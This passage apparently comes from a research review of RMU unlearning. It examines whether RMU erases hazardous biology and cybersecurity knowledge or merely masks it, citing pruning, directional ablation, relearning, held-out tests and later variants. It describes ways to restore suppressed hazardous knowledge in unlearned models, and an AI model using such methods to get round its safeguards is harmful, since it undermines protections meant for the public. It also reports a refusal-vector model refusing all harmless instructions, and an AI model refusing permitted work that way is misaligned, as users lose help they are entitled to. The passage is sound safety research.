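Pruning tests the weights more directly. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 54.0% by setting 0.9% of its weights to zero. That is about 65 million weights, roughly a third as many as in the three matrices that RMU retrains.

To choose them, they used a standard importance score called SNIP, which multiplies a weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and ignores the sign. The score is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1.

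The table compares this with the logit lens on the same models. Accuracies are for biology, in percent.

| Training | Normal output | Best layer with the logit lens | Weights removed | After pruning | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 0.9% | 54.0 | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 2.0% | 40.4 | 31% |
| DPO | 27.9 | 48.2 | 2.4% | 50.4 | 62% |

The RMU model seems to retain the least knowledge of the three models when judged by its activations, but the most when judged by the effect of pruning some of its weights. The weights that matter only on hazardous text were mostly interfering with its answers. Pruning them lowered MMLU accuracy only from 57.1% to 56.5%, so it did little harm to the model's other abilities.

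Setting some of the model's weights to zero raised its accuracy by 24 points on a test of 1,273 questions. It seems far more likely that the remaining weights already held the knowledge than that the deletion added it, since setting weights to zero doesn't ordinarily teach a model facts. A careful enough choice of which of the 7 billion weights to delete could in principle add information, because making that choice is a way of fitting the model to data, but this choice came from a general importance score.

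It is less clear why pruning didn't recover the other 10 points. Some of the added vector may have remained, or the deleted weights may have been useful before RMU changed them. Deleting the same weights from the base model would help to separate these explanations, because a 10-point drop in its accuracy would show that the weights were useful before RMU.

### Did RMU erase part of the knowledge?

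The argument that RMU erased some knowledge rests on Arditi and Chughtai's idea that it repurposed neurons whose old output the model needed on hazardous text. Their direct check of this idea was inconclusive, but one of their sample answers fits it. When asked for a specific fact about a virus, the base model gave one, while the ablated model wrote fluently that none was known.

RMU can change the direction of a neuron's output without erasing the neuron's original contribution. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 neurons in layer 7 fire with strength 0.5 on a hazardous token and that each has output weights of norm 1. To add a vector of norm 6.5 along u, each neuron's output weights need to gain only 0.065 in that direction, since 200 × 0.5 × 0.065 = 6.5. This turns each neuron's output by less than 4 degrees. The original contributions are still there, and the small additions sum to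 a large vector only because they all point the same way.

The forget term does also push towards erasing. For a neuron in the target layer, the average push on its output weights is proportional to:

a × (c·u − m) − cov(f, h)

Here f is how strongly the neuron fires on a token, a is the average of f over the forget set, h is the token's activation, and m is the mean activation. The covariance cov(f, h) is a vector that describes how the activation tends to differ when the neuron fires more than usual. The a × (c·u − m) part has the same direction for every neuron and builds the added vector. The covariance part, which is the one that could erase knowledge, is different for each neuron and opposes whatever accompanies that neuron's firing, including the neuron's own output.

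At the start of training, m is far from the target, so the push to build the added vector is at its strongest. As m approaches c·u, this push fades and the erasing push matters more. If this is right, a short training run should mostly add a vector, and a longer one should erase more. (The calculation leaves out the retain term, which resists both, and the details of how the training algorithm scales its steps.)

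The full recovery with a separate direction for each layer suggests that RMU erased little knowledge from the released Zephyr-7B. Most of what Arditi and Chughtai called deep unlearning therefore seems to be knowledge that their single direction per subject failed to recover. An intervention that recovers some answers shows that at least that much knowledge remained, but the answers it fails to recover may still be in the model.

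The fuller recovery is still consistent with some erasure. In biology, ablation brought the score to 0.3 points above the original model's. If we treat the two scores as independent samples of 1,273 questions, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so there could be a true loss of up to 3.4 points, about a tenth of what unlearning had removed. In cybersecurity, ablation left the score 1 point below the original, and by the same calculation the loss could be up to 4.1 points, more than a quarter of the much smaller drop caused by unlearning. Both models answered the same questions, so the real margins are probably narrower.

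The Llama-3-8B replication supports the same conclusion. Ablation left 43% of the biology gap open, but *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also reports that further training on school mathematics raised the RMU model's biology score to 69.5%, close to the base model's 73.2%. Mathematics problems don't teach virology, so most of the knowledge that ablation failed to recover must still have been in the weights.

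RMU may still have erased some knowledge without the test detecting it. Even if layers 5 to 7 no longer contribute their share, later layers may contain enough of the same information to choose the right letter. A more direct test would split RMU's weight change into the part that writes along the added directions and the rest, then apply only the rest to the base model. Any resulting drop in the model's biology accuracy would measure what RMU did to the knowledge beyond hiding it.

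## What does recovery after a little further training show?

Pruning and directional ablation remove something from an unlearned model, so they can hardly teach it biology, but further training can. If a model regains its lost answers through further training (relearning), the answers may have come from the new text or may have been in the weights all along.

You can separate these possibilities by training on text that doesn't contain the answers. For example, a model might answer 30% of a set of virology questions correctly after unlearning, and 60% after further training on a cookbook. The cookbook contains no virology, so the training must have removed an obstacle to answers that were still stored in the weights. The same rise after training on a virology textbook would prove very little, because the model could have learned the answers from the textbook.

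Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact standard for removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer (1948) only if the unlearned weights would look the same, apart from chance variation in training, in a world where the right answer was 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it, then removal means:

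I(U(θ); Y) = 0

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can compute it directly for a model with billions of weights. But if the model gives the right answers again after training on text that contains no information about Y, *I* can't have been zero before that training.

### From the forget set to school mathematics

The forget set is the closest text to the hazardous subject. Łucki and colleagues trained the released Zephyr-7B on five samples from it, which were abstracts of biology papers. Biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the gap. Training on five cybersecurity samples raised cybersecurity accuracy from 27.7% to 41.7%, also recovering 94% of the gap.

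This text does contain hazardous biology, but too little to explain the result. The rise in the biology score corresponds to about 414 more right answers, and five abstracts can't contain the answers to 414 different questions.

Łucki and colleagues then trained the model on 10 samples from the biology retain set, a collection of harmless biology papers. Accuracy reached 61.6%, and training on 1,000 samples fully restored it. They call these samples unrelated, which is fair with respect to the specific test answers but overstates how far the samples are from the subject. Li and colleagues had avoided this text when training with RMU because they feared it would reteach what the model was supposed to unlearn.

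Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, further trained unlearned models on text only loosely related to the test questions. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the topics, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background that didn't answer any test question. Their main results concern other unlearning methods, but they also tested a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% for the base model.

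The RMU model's written answers barely improved. Their average rating from GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 1.89 to 2.24, far below the base model's 5.92. Most of the answers were still one repeated token. Hu and colleagues then set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before training on the same paragraphs. This raised the written answers' score to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. Zeroing a layer destroys any knowledge in it, so most of what the model needed to write relevant answers must have been elsewhere.

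In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained unlearned models on text even further from biology, a collection of general web pages called OpenWebText. Biology accuracy rose from 14.6% to 65.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 10.8% to 72.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The starting scores are below chance because the unlearned models often gave no usable answer. In most cases, a tenth of the training was enough for accuracy to recover. This text isn't entirely free of biology either, since a large sample of the web will include some pages about viruses.

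An informal 2026 replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, for the further training. Biology accuracy rose from 28.1% to 69.5% afterward.

| Training text | Model | Unlearned | After training | Base | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 forget-set samples | Zephyr-7B | 29.9 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 94% |
| 10 harmless biology samples | Zephyr-7B | 29.9 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 92% |
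| General background on 15 questions | Zephyr-7B | 30.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 83% |
| Web pages | Zephyr-7B | 14.6 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 99% |
| Web pages | Llama-3-8B | 10.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 102% |
| School mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 28.1 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 92% |

The figures are percent accuracy on the biology questions, except in the third row, where the base score suggests that Hu and colleagues used the whole test.

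The table shows no trend toward less recovery as the training text gets further from biology. If the models were learning the facts from that text, recovery should shrink with distance, and no amount of mathematical text should restore any knowledge. The comparison is rough, because the studies that used more distant text also trained on much more of it.

Further training can also raise a score by repairing general damage from unlearning. In the mathematics experiment, a model unlearned with GradDiff gained 27.7 points in biology and 29.8 points on MMLU, where it had been at chance. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar case with gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B. General repair can't explain the RMU model's gain in biology, because its MMLU score fell by 3.3 points during the same training, from 62.5% to 59.2%. Its biology score ended 3.7 points below the base model's,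 and the mathematics training may also have caused that loss.

In one contrary result, Dang and colleagues trained unlearned models on samples from Wikitext, which was the retain set, and the models' WMDP accuracy stayed well below the base model's. Distance from biology doesn't explain this, because Wikipedia articles are no further from biology than arithmetic is.

### Training on some of the facts and testing on others

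Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows training on the unlearned subject itself. They take a set of independent facts, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing some of these facts doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The researchers unlearn all the facts, then split them at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V. They train the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

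Training on T can't teach the model the facts in V, but it can undo whatever stops the model from answering, because unlearning targeted T and V in the same way. So if the model's score on V rises more than that of a model that never knew the facts and got the same training, the extra rise comes from information that was still in the weights.

They used four sets of facts:

- dates of major events in the twentieth century
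- MMLU questions, grouped into subjects with little in common
- a filtered version of WMDP
- birth years of invented people, which they first had to teach the models

Many WMDP questions share a template or draw on the same piece of information, so filtering reduced the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. In every set, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

The models, mainly Llama 3 8B, unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but the further training and the test used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger compared RMU with gradient difference (another name for GradDiff) and with training on wrong answers. In the main comparison they counted only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep. Their measure is:

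recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the base model after the same training

The recovery rate was above 88% with every method, including RMU, for the three sets of facts the models had learned in their original training. Deeb and Roger also ran the test on the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

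A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much lost accuracy returned, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. Suppose that the base model scores 64% and the unlearned model 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the unlearned model's score rises to 56.3%, which closes 77% of the gap. A model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 39%. The scores on V also have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Deeb and Roger report the best of several training runs, which inflates the scores slightly, though it inflates the base model's score too.

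Stronger unlearning didn't help much. For the dates, RMU's retain weight α was lowered until accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%. Training on T still produced high accuracy on V, so the need to preserve other knowledge didn't explain why RMU had failed to erase the dates.

The invented birth years are the most informative case for RMU. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, which confirms that T reveals almost nothing about the answers in V. Models unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, close to what a model without the knowledge would get, so an unlearning method can pass this test. RMU's recovery rate was still high on these facts, which the other two methods seem to have largely removed.

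Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. Random facts may also be easier to erase because nothing connects them, although the model recovered exact dates of events, which are almost as isolated.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years by training only the second half, so the first half still had everything it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%.

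A negative result would be weaker evidence. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not uncover the facts in V even though they were still there.

Later work has repeated this kind of test on RMU. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), training an RMU model on one half of WMDP brought its accuracy on the other half to between 45% and 51%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 28.7% to 54.6% in cybersecurity, closing 90% of the gap, and from 26.7% to 49.8% in biology, closing 62%. The biology recovery is the weakest in any of these held-out tests. However, RMU had also cut that model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, so general damage to the model may explain some of the accuracy that didn't come back.

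### Why RMU is quick to reverse

RMU is easier to undo than the methods that work on a model's outputs. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, training on five forget-set samples closed 94% of the gap in biology for the RMU model, 81% for DPO and 51% for NPO. On Llama-3-8B, training on school mathematics recovered 92% for RMU and 48% for NPO. RMU on Zephyr-7B was one of the two most extreme cases in the TRIAGE tests, starting near chance and regaining 27.8 points. The methods that looked best before relearning generally regained the most.

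The likely reason is the shape of the change. RMU retrains three matrices, and the ablation results suggest that most of what matters in the change lies along very few directions. In the simplest case, with a single direction u, each retrained matrix becomes:

new weights = old weights + u·gᵀ

where g lists how much each neuron has gained along u, and u·gᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of u with an entry of g. The matrix has about 58.7 million entries. But u has 4,096 entries and g has 14,336, so 18,432 numbers describe the whole change. To cancel it, training doesn't have to rediscover any biology. It only has to shrink g.

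Every text in which the added vector does harm also pushes the weights in the same direction, against u. Ten pushes of size 1 in the same direction add up to 10, whereas ten in unrelated directions add up to only about 3.2. A few examples are therefore enough to remove a shared obstacle, while anything specific to one text mostly averages out.

Training also doesn't have to cancel the vector completely. In the running example, halving the vector raises the content's share of the total norm from 0.42 to 0.68, and raises the content's part of an attention score from 0.18 to 0.46 of its normal size.

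This account fits training on biology well. It is less obvious why training on mathematics should also work, since RMU leaves the activations on harmless text almost unchanged. Random disturbance of the weights is unlikely to be enough, because breaking the mechanism takes coordinated changes across many neurons. In the earlier illustration, small gains along u in 200 neurons add up to a vector of norm 6.5, while random changes of the same size would typically add up to only about 0.46.

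That push could come from the small errors that RMU leaves on ordinary text. Doshi and Stickland measured perplexity on OpenWebText and found that RMU had raised it from 7.90 to 8.49 for Zephyr-7B and from 13.6 to 16.5 for Llama-3-8B. Ordinary training lowers the loss on ordinary text, and undoing RMU is one way to lower it. This would also explain the odd result with Wikitext. RMU's retain term had kept the model close to the base model on that text, so there would be few errors for further training to correct. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

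### Do the activations move back?

Xiao and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They recorded MLP activations on the forget set in Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They then split the activations into principal components, perpendicular directions ranked by how much the base model's activations vary along them. For each component they computed:

recovery ratio = (unlearned − relearned) / (unlearned − base)

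where each term is the activation's length along that component. A ratio of 1 means that relearning has completely reversed the change. Along the few dominant components, the ratio was often above 0.9, and it was much lower along the minor ones.

They derive an approximate law for this, in which σ² is the variance along a component, T the number of relearning steps and k a constant:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

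If k·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change in that component. In the same time, it reverses only 3% of the change in a component with a hundredth of the variance.

The curves in their main analysis are for gradient ascent, although they report the same pattern for other unlearning losses. It isn't clear that the law applies to RMU. RMU draws its direction u without using the model's activations, so u should be spread over thousands of components, nearly all of them minor, and the law would predict slow recovery. The law could still predict fast recovery if RMU creates a dominant direction of its own. In the unlearned model, the shared vector along u is among the largest components of the activations on hazardous text, even if the base model hardly used that direction.

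*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) adds some indirect evidence. It compares standard RMU with a version that moves the activations on the forget set further from their original values, and the standard version regained the unlearned text more sharply under relearning. The paper suggests that a larger shift may take more training to undo. (Other researchers try to slow relearning directly, for example with the add-on to RMU in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026).)

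No published work seems to have measured how RMU's added vector changes during relearning. This would be simple to measure on the released Zephyr-7B by recording the component of the layer-7 activations along the added direction after every few training texts. If the explanation above is right, that component should shrink early, as the model recovers its answers. If the model recovered its answers while the component stayed the same, the later layers would have to be learning to compensate for the vector instead.

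## How much of the recovered test accuracy is recovered knowledge?

Almost all the recovery figures so far are multiple-choice scores. The evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's answer and ignores every other token. If the letters have logits of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and the word "The" has a logit of 12, the evaluator records A even though the model would write "The".

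Łucki and colleagues chose this method because it can detect knowledge in a model that refuses to answer. For the same reason, a model can get credit for answers it couldn't write down or explain.

### Why the right letter is easier than the right text

A multiple-choice question shows the right answer, so the model only has to prefer it to three others and get one token right. A written answer takes many tokens, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. If each token had a 95% chance of being acceptable, all the tokens in a 50-token answer would be acceptable only 8% of the time.

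Some test questions can be answered from the options alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that three models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions (32%) without seeing the question. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 1.6% of the questions.

A model that spotted the right option in those 405 cases and guessed on the rest would score about 49%. So some of the accuracy that RMU removes, and some of what later returns, may reflect skill at spotting likely-looking options, though this can itself require some knowledge of biology. That skill can't explain the 64.7% that Zephyr-7B reached after directional ablation, but a recovery to about 50% would on its own be weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

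Choosing a letter is partly separate from writing an answer in ordinary chat models too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) traced the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B through its layers on WMDP questions. The probability of the right letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. When the questions came without options, the model refused many of them, and its tendency to refuse grew gradually from about layer 11. It chose the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused as on those it never refused. A model may therefore have knowledge that its written answers don't show.

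### Reading the recovered answers

The informal 2026 replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored the models' answer letters and also examined the text they wrote. This audit covered questions on which the chosen answer changed after an intervention, and it sorted the texts into three groups. In the first, the reasoning supported the right answer. In the second, the model chose the right answer but the text didn't support it (a format artefact). In the third, the explanation contradicted the choice or made no sense.

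As a control, the researcher also read the texts for questions the model had answered correctly throughout. The table gives percentages for the RMU model and a model trained with a variant of RMU.

| Model and answers | Sound support | Format artefact | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, right throughout | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| Variant, changed | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| Variant, right throughout | 60 | 10 | 30 |

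Every percentage matches a whole number of answers out of 30, so each row may come from only 30 answers. If so, the 40% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

The RMU model contradicted itself just as often on answers it had never lost as on recovered ones, while the base model did so in only about 6.7% of cases. The contradictions therefore seem to come from lasting damage to the model's writing and are weak evidence of whether a particular answer was recovered, so the first row alone doesn't show that most of the recovery was empty. The better comparison is between 40% and 63%, which suggests that recovered answers had sound support about two thirds as often as answers that were right all along.

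Lucky guesses could explain many of the format artefacts, because they have no sound reasoning behind them. The RMU model scored 53.9% after directional ablation, and if it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about 29% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because the answers that were right throughout should also include some lucky guesses, and the audit found no artefacts among those answers for RMU.

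A smaller check after the training on school mathematics, in which the researcher knew which texts came from which model, showed a similar pattern.

Test accuracy can overstate how much usable knowledge a model has recovered, most clearly in another model from the same project. Removing a direction from a model unlearned with NPO raised its biology accuracy from 26.6% to 56.4%, a larger gain than RMU's. Yet this model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so a user couldn't have got an explanation from it. Its answer letters still depended on the questions and options, so some useful information had reached the output.

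### Fluent answers that are wrong

The opposite also happens. Łucki and colleagues collected 24 texts that an automated search had produced to restore the RMU model's answers, and placed each before the WMDP questions. They compared the RMU model's accuracy with the perplexity of its written answers under the base model.

When accuracy was below 40%, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. Above that, the model's accuracy varied widely among the texts that produced the most natural-sounding answers, and the texts that gave the highest accuracy didn't always produce the most natural answers. Some texts made the model conversational again, but its answers were often confident and wrong. With others, it picked many of the right letters, but its writing stayed unreadable.

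This fits the earlier point that an average activation for biology may be enough to produce fluent text but not correct answers. Łucki and colleagues point out that an automated judge or a keyword search of the reply could wrongly count a cooperative tone as recovered knowledge.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured written answers on a larger scale. They used a classifier to decide whether each answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct implied the correct one. Before unlearning, 70% did. The share fell to 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO, although letter accuracy was almost the same for both methods, at 27% and 28%.

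RMU changed the order of the four letters' logits but otherwise left the logits fairly close to the original model's, while NPO pushed all four letters down. (The 16% may include some luck. In the paper's example, the original model answers by naming one of the options, so a model could sometimes be right by copying an option at random.)

Fan and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further, on the forget set or on unrelated tasks. Across the twelve methods they compared, the models' written answers generally improved along with their multiple-choice scores, so the recovery was not limited to picking the right letter.

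### Can a recovery test supply the answers itself?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many recovery tests can't show whether unlearning failed, partly because a test may add new information to the model.

Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it couldn't have known the answers beforehand. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the question set. There are ten questions per author, so the model may also have learned facts about an author from one question and used them on another, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Either way, higher accuracy after training on supposedly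 unrelated questions doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge.

They make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 53.9% with one of their optimised texts. Feng and colleagues estimate how much information it would take to supply the answers directly:

1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The optimised text can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain the answers. An estimate of the bits needed is too high if it ignores guessing, which already gets a quarter of the questions right. The theoretical minimum for raising accuracy from 25% to 54% is about 0.28 bits per question, or 350 bits in total.

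A prompt can raise accuracy even when there is no unlearning to undo. In one experiment, researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used this copy to search for a prompt. When they gave that prompt to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The text has room for the answers but may not contain them. Both searches used only a handful of test questions, whose answers amount to little more than a dozen bits, yet accuracy rose on hundreds of others. The text may have helped the original Llama model use knowledge it already had, or deal better with the question format. The experiment shows that a prompt can raise a score for reasons unrelated to unlearning, but not that the prompt supplied the model with biology knowledge.

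### Letters, wording and effort

Feng and colleagues' other objection is that the result depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. They compare two rules:

letter answer = the letter ℓ with the highest P(ℓ | question and options)

text answer = the option a with the highest (1/|a|) × log P(a | question)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the option, so the text rule picks the option whose wording the model assigns the highest probability per token. After further training, unlearned models tended to regain the base model's accuracy under the letter rule but not under the text rule, and this difference was clearest for NPO.

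With the optimised text, the RMU model also showed a large gap between its accuracy by letters, 53.9%, and its accuracy when Feng and colleagues checked what it wrote, 26.3%. The two numbers aren't on the same scale, because a model can get a quarter of the letters right by chance but not a quarter of the written answers. But Feng and colleagues describe the improvement in written answers as small.

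They also measured how hard it is to make a model produce the right answer, using the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = tokens in the answer / tokens in the shortest added text that elicits it

A 10-token answer has a ratio of 2.5 if it takes 4 tokens of added text to elicit, and 1.25 if it takes 8. A lower ratio means the answer is harder to elicit. Feng and colleagues tested versions of Zephyr-7B on the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject. The table gives the median ratios for eliciting the wording of the right answer. The NPO column uses the model unlearned on that subject.

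| Subject | Base model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2.75 |
| Chemistry (not unlearned) | 1.67 | 1.67 | – |

By this measure, RMU does better than NPO. Biology answers typically need twice as much added text as in the base model, while chemistry answers are no harder to elicit. The ranking depends on the task, though. When the correct letter only had to score higher than the other three, both methods slightly reduced the success rate. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced the rate a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate and NPO increased it.

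These ratios may make RMU look stronger than it is, because finding the shortest text requires an automated search, and RMU can leave that search without a useful gradient.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for future tests. A test should add as little information as possible to the model ("minimal information injection"), and it should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing ("downstream task awareness"). They want evaluators to set and disclose a limit on the added information, report results in several answer formats, and use measures of memorisation as a strict benchmark. If a model meets the memorisation criterion for an answer, the information is very probably there, but a negative result is inconclusive.

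### Which recovery results does this weaken?

The objection about added information applies most directly to further training on related text. Feng and colleagues cite as a leading example the 62.4% accuracy that the RMU model reached after training on five samples. They describe the samples as harmless retain-set text, but Łucki and colleagues' results table says they came from the forget set, which makes the objection more relevant.

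The forget set is a poor source of test answers. *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46.1% of correct cybersecurity answers share even one longer keyword with the whole forget set. The figure for biology is 92.9%, but many matches in both subjects are coincidental. A few samples from the forget set could contain only a tiny part of what a model needs to answer the test questions.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology, so these models never had the knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. If a few abstracts could teach the RMU model most of the answers, that much text should have taught the filtered models quickly. The comparison is approximate because the models differ in other ways, but it strongly suggests that RMU left the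 knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger's control with invented birth years supports the same conclusion, because a model that had never learned them gained little from the same training.

Training on mathematics can't teach a model virology. The RMU model's general accuracy also fell during that training, so a recovery of general ability doesn't explain the gain in test accuracy. By contrast, the general accuracy of the gradient-ascent model in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* rose from 26.3% to 54.5% during relearning.

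Łucki and colleagues argue that methods that leave the weights unchanged can only reach knowledge the weights still contain. That isn't strictly true of prompts, which can supply information themselves, so it is harder to judge how much of the accuracy they recover is recovered knowledge.

Directional ablation also leaves the weights unchanged. It has almost no way to supply the answer to any particular question, because it applies the same operation to every question and the direction, a difference in means, isn't fitted to the test answers. This is true even though a direction in Zephyr-7B consists of 4,096 numbers, which could in principle hold more information than the optimised text. If a researcher tried 16 settings and kept the one with the best test score, that choice would add at most 4 bits of information about the test answers.

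The objection about answer formats applies to ablation as much as to the other tests. Ablation gives good evidence that RMU preserved most of the information needed to choose the right letter on multiple-choice questions, but less evidence that the model can again explain a procedure or answer a follow-up question. The most complete recovery, on Zephyr-7B with a separate direction removed at each layer, was measured by multiple-choice accuracy, and nobody seems to have published a grading of that model's written answers.

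## Do later variants of RMU leave less to recover?

Some later variants resist further training better than RMU does, though most of the evidence comes from their developers. In an informal test of one variant, however, directional ablation recovered about as much knowledge as it does from RMU.

RMU is easy to undo because it mostly adds one vector, shared by all hazardous text, and leaves much of the activation's original content in place. A variant could leave less to recover by removing more of that content or by making a change that is harder to cancel. Adaptive RMU scales the target to the activation's length but still uses one shared direction. Adding noise to fix RMU's problems with harmless questions made relearning faster.

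### Activations perpendicular to their old values

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, have no fixed target. They push each hazardous activation to be perpendicular to the base model's activation for the same token. A related method, MLP Breaking (Sondej and Yang, 2025), does this to the outputs of the MLPs. Xiao and colleagues write its loss as:

forget term = average over forget-set tokens of max(0, h(t)·h₀(t) / ‖h₀(t)‖²)

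Here h and h₀ are MLP outputs. The term is 1 before training and falls to 0 once the new output is perpendicular to the old one or points away from it.

Training can make different tokens' outputs perpendicular to their old values by adding the same vector to each, even though the old values differ. Suppose two hazardous tokens have the old outputs (3, 1) and (3, −1). Adding (−10/3, 0) to both gives (−1/3, 1) and (−1/3, −1), each perpendicular to its old value. The second entry, which tells the two tokens apart, hasn't changed.

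Xiao and colleagues tested MLP Breaking on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's method, which trains the model on some of the unlearned questions and tests it on the others. Accuracy on the held-out biology questions rose from 29.9% to 58.8%, closing 85% of the gap to the base model, compared with 62% for RMU. On the cybersecurity questions, training closed 94% of the gap for MLP Breaking and 90% for RMU. This is only indirect evidence about circuit breakers, but it suggests that a perpendicular target doesn't by itself make unlearning last.

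### Concept vectors as targets

*Beyond Forgetting* trains the model's activations on hazardous text towards their old values plus c times w, a vector that represents a concept such as truthfulness. For truthfulness, w is the weight vector, scaled to norm 1, of a linear classifier trained to separate activations on true answers from activations on false ones.

The resulting models lose about as much accuracy on hazardous questions as models trained with a random vector, and their behavior also shifts toward the concept the vector represents. With the truthfulness vector, Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9% on questions with a single right answer, compared with 38.4% when a random vector was used.

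The effect on refusals was much larger. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 3.8% of harmless instructions before unlearning, 4.8% after unlearning with a random vector, and 100% after unlearning with a refusal vector. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, so MMLU, the usual check for wider damage, would not have revealed the increase in refusals.

These prompts had nothing to do with weapons, so the retain term apparently didn't keep the refusal vector entirely out of the model's activations on ordinary instructions. A random vector might leak just as much without anybody noticing, because the later layers don't turn a small amount of it into any particular behavior. This would fit the traces that classifiers can find in RMU models on harmless text.

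A second method in the same paper is supposed to remove a concept from hazardous activations. Its target is:

h₀ − c (h₀·w) w

With c = 1, this is directional ablation. But for truthfulness on Zephyr-7B, the researchers set c to 50, which reverses the component along w and makes it 49 times as long. If the component was 0.5, the target is −24.5. So in practice this method also adds a long vector, whose length varies with the text.

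That may be why the method fails with a random direction, which left the WMDP score at 50.2%, compared with 32.9% for the truthfulness vector. An activation of norm 3 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.047 along a random direction. Multiplying that component by 50 gives about 2.3, which is still less than the norm of the content it would have to mask.

The paper also tests how much the unlearning depends on a fixed direction. Using one random vector throughout lowered the WMDP score to 26.5% and the cosine similarity between the old and new activations to 0.11. Drawing a new random vector at every step left the score at 53.1% and the similarity at 0.98, because successive steps pulled in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. This supports the view that RMU-style training works by building up a shared vector.

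Because the first method's target includes the old activation, its changes should in principle be easier to reverse than RMU's. *Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges that both of its methods may be "superficial masking". It presents them as tools for studying side effects and does not claim that they are more robust.

### Choosing which entries to change

The entries of RMU's target are all similar in size, including those that matter for harmless text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SRMU, a method that concentrates the change on the entries most associated with the forget set.

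It first averages the target-layer activations over forget-set text and over retain-set text, giving two vectors, f and r. One of three ways to score the importance of entry i is:

importance = log(1 + fᵢ / rᵢ)

SRMU divides all the scores by the largest, so the most important entry scores 1. It then gives each score a random sign and multiplies it by a constant c. The resulting vector replaces c·u in RMU's forget term, and the retain term stays the same.

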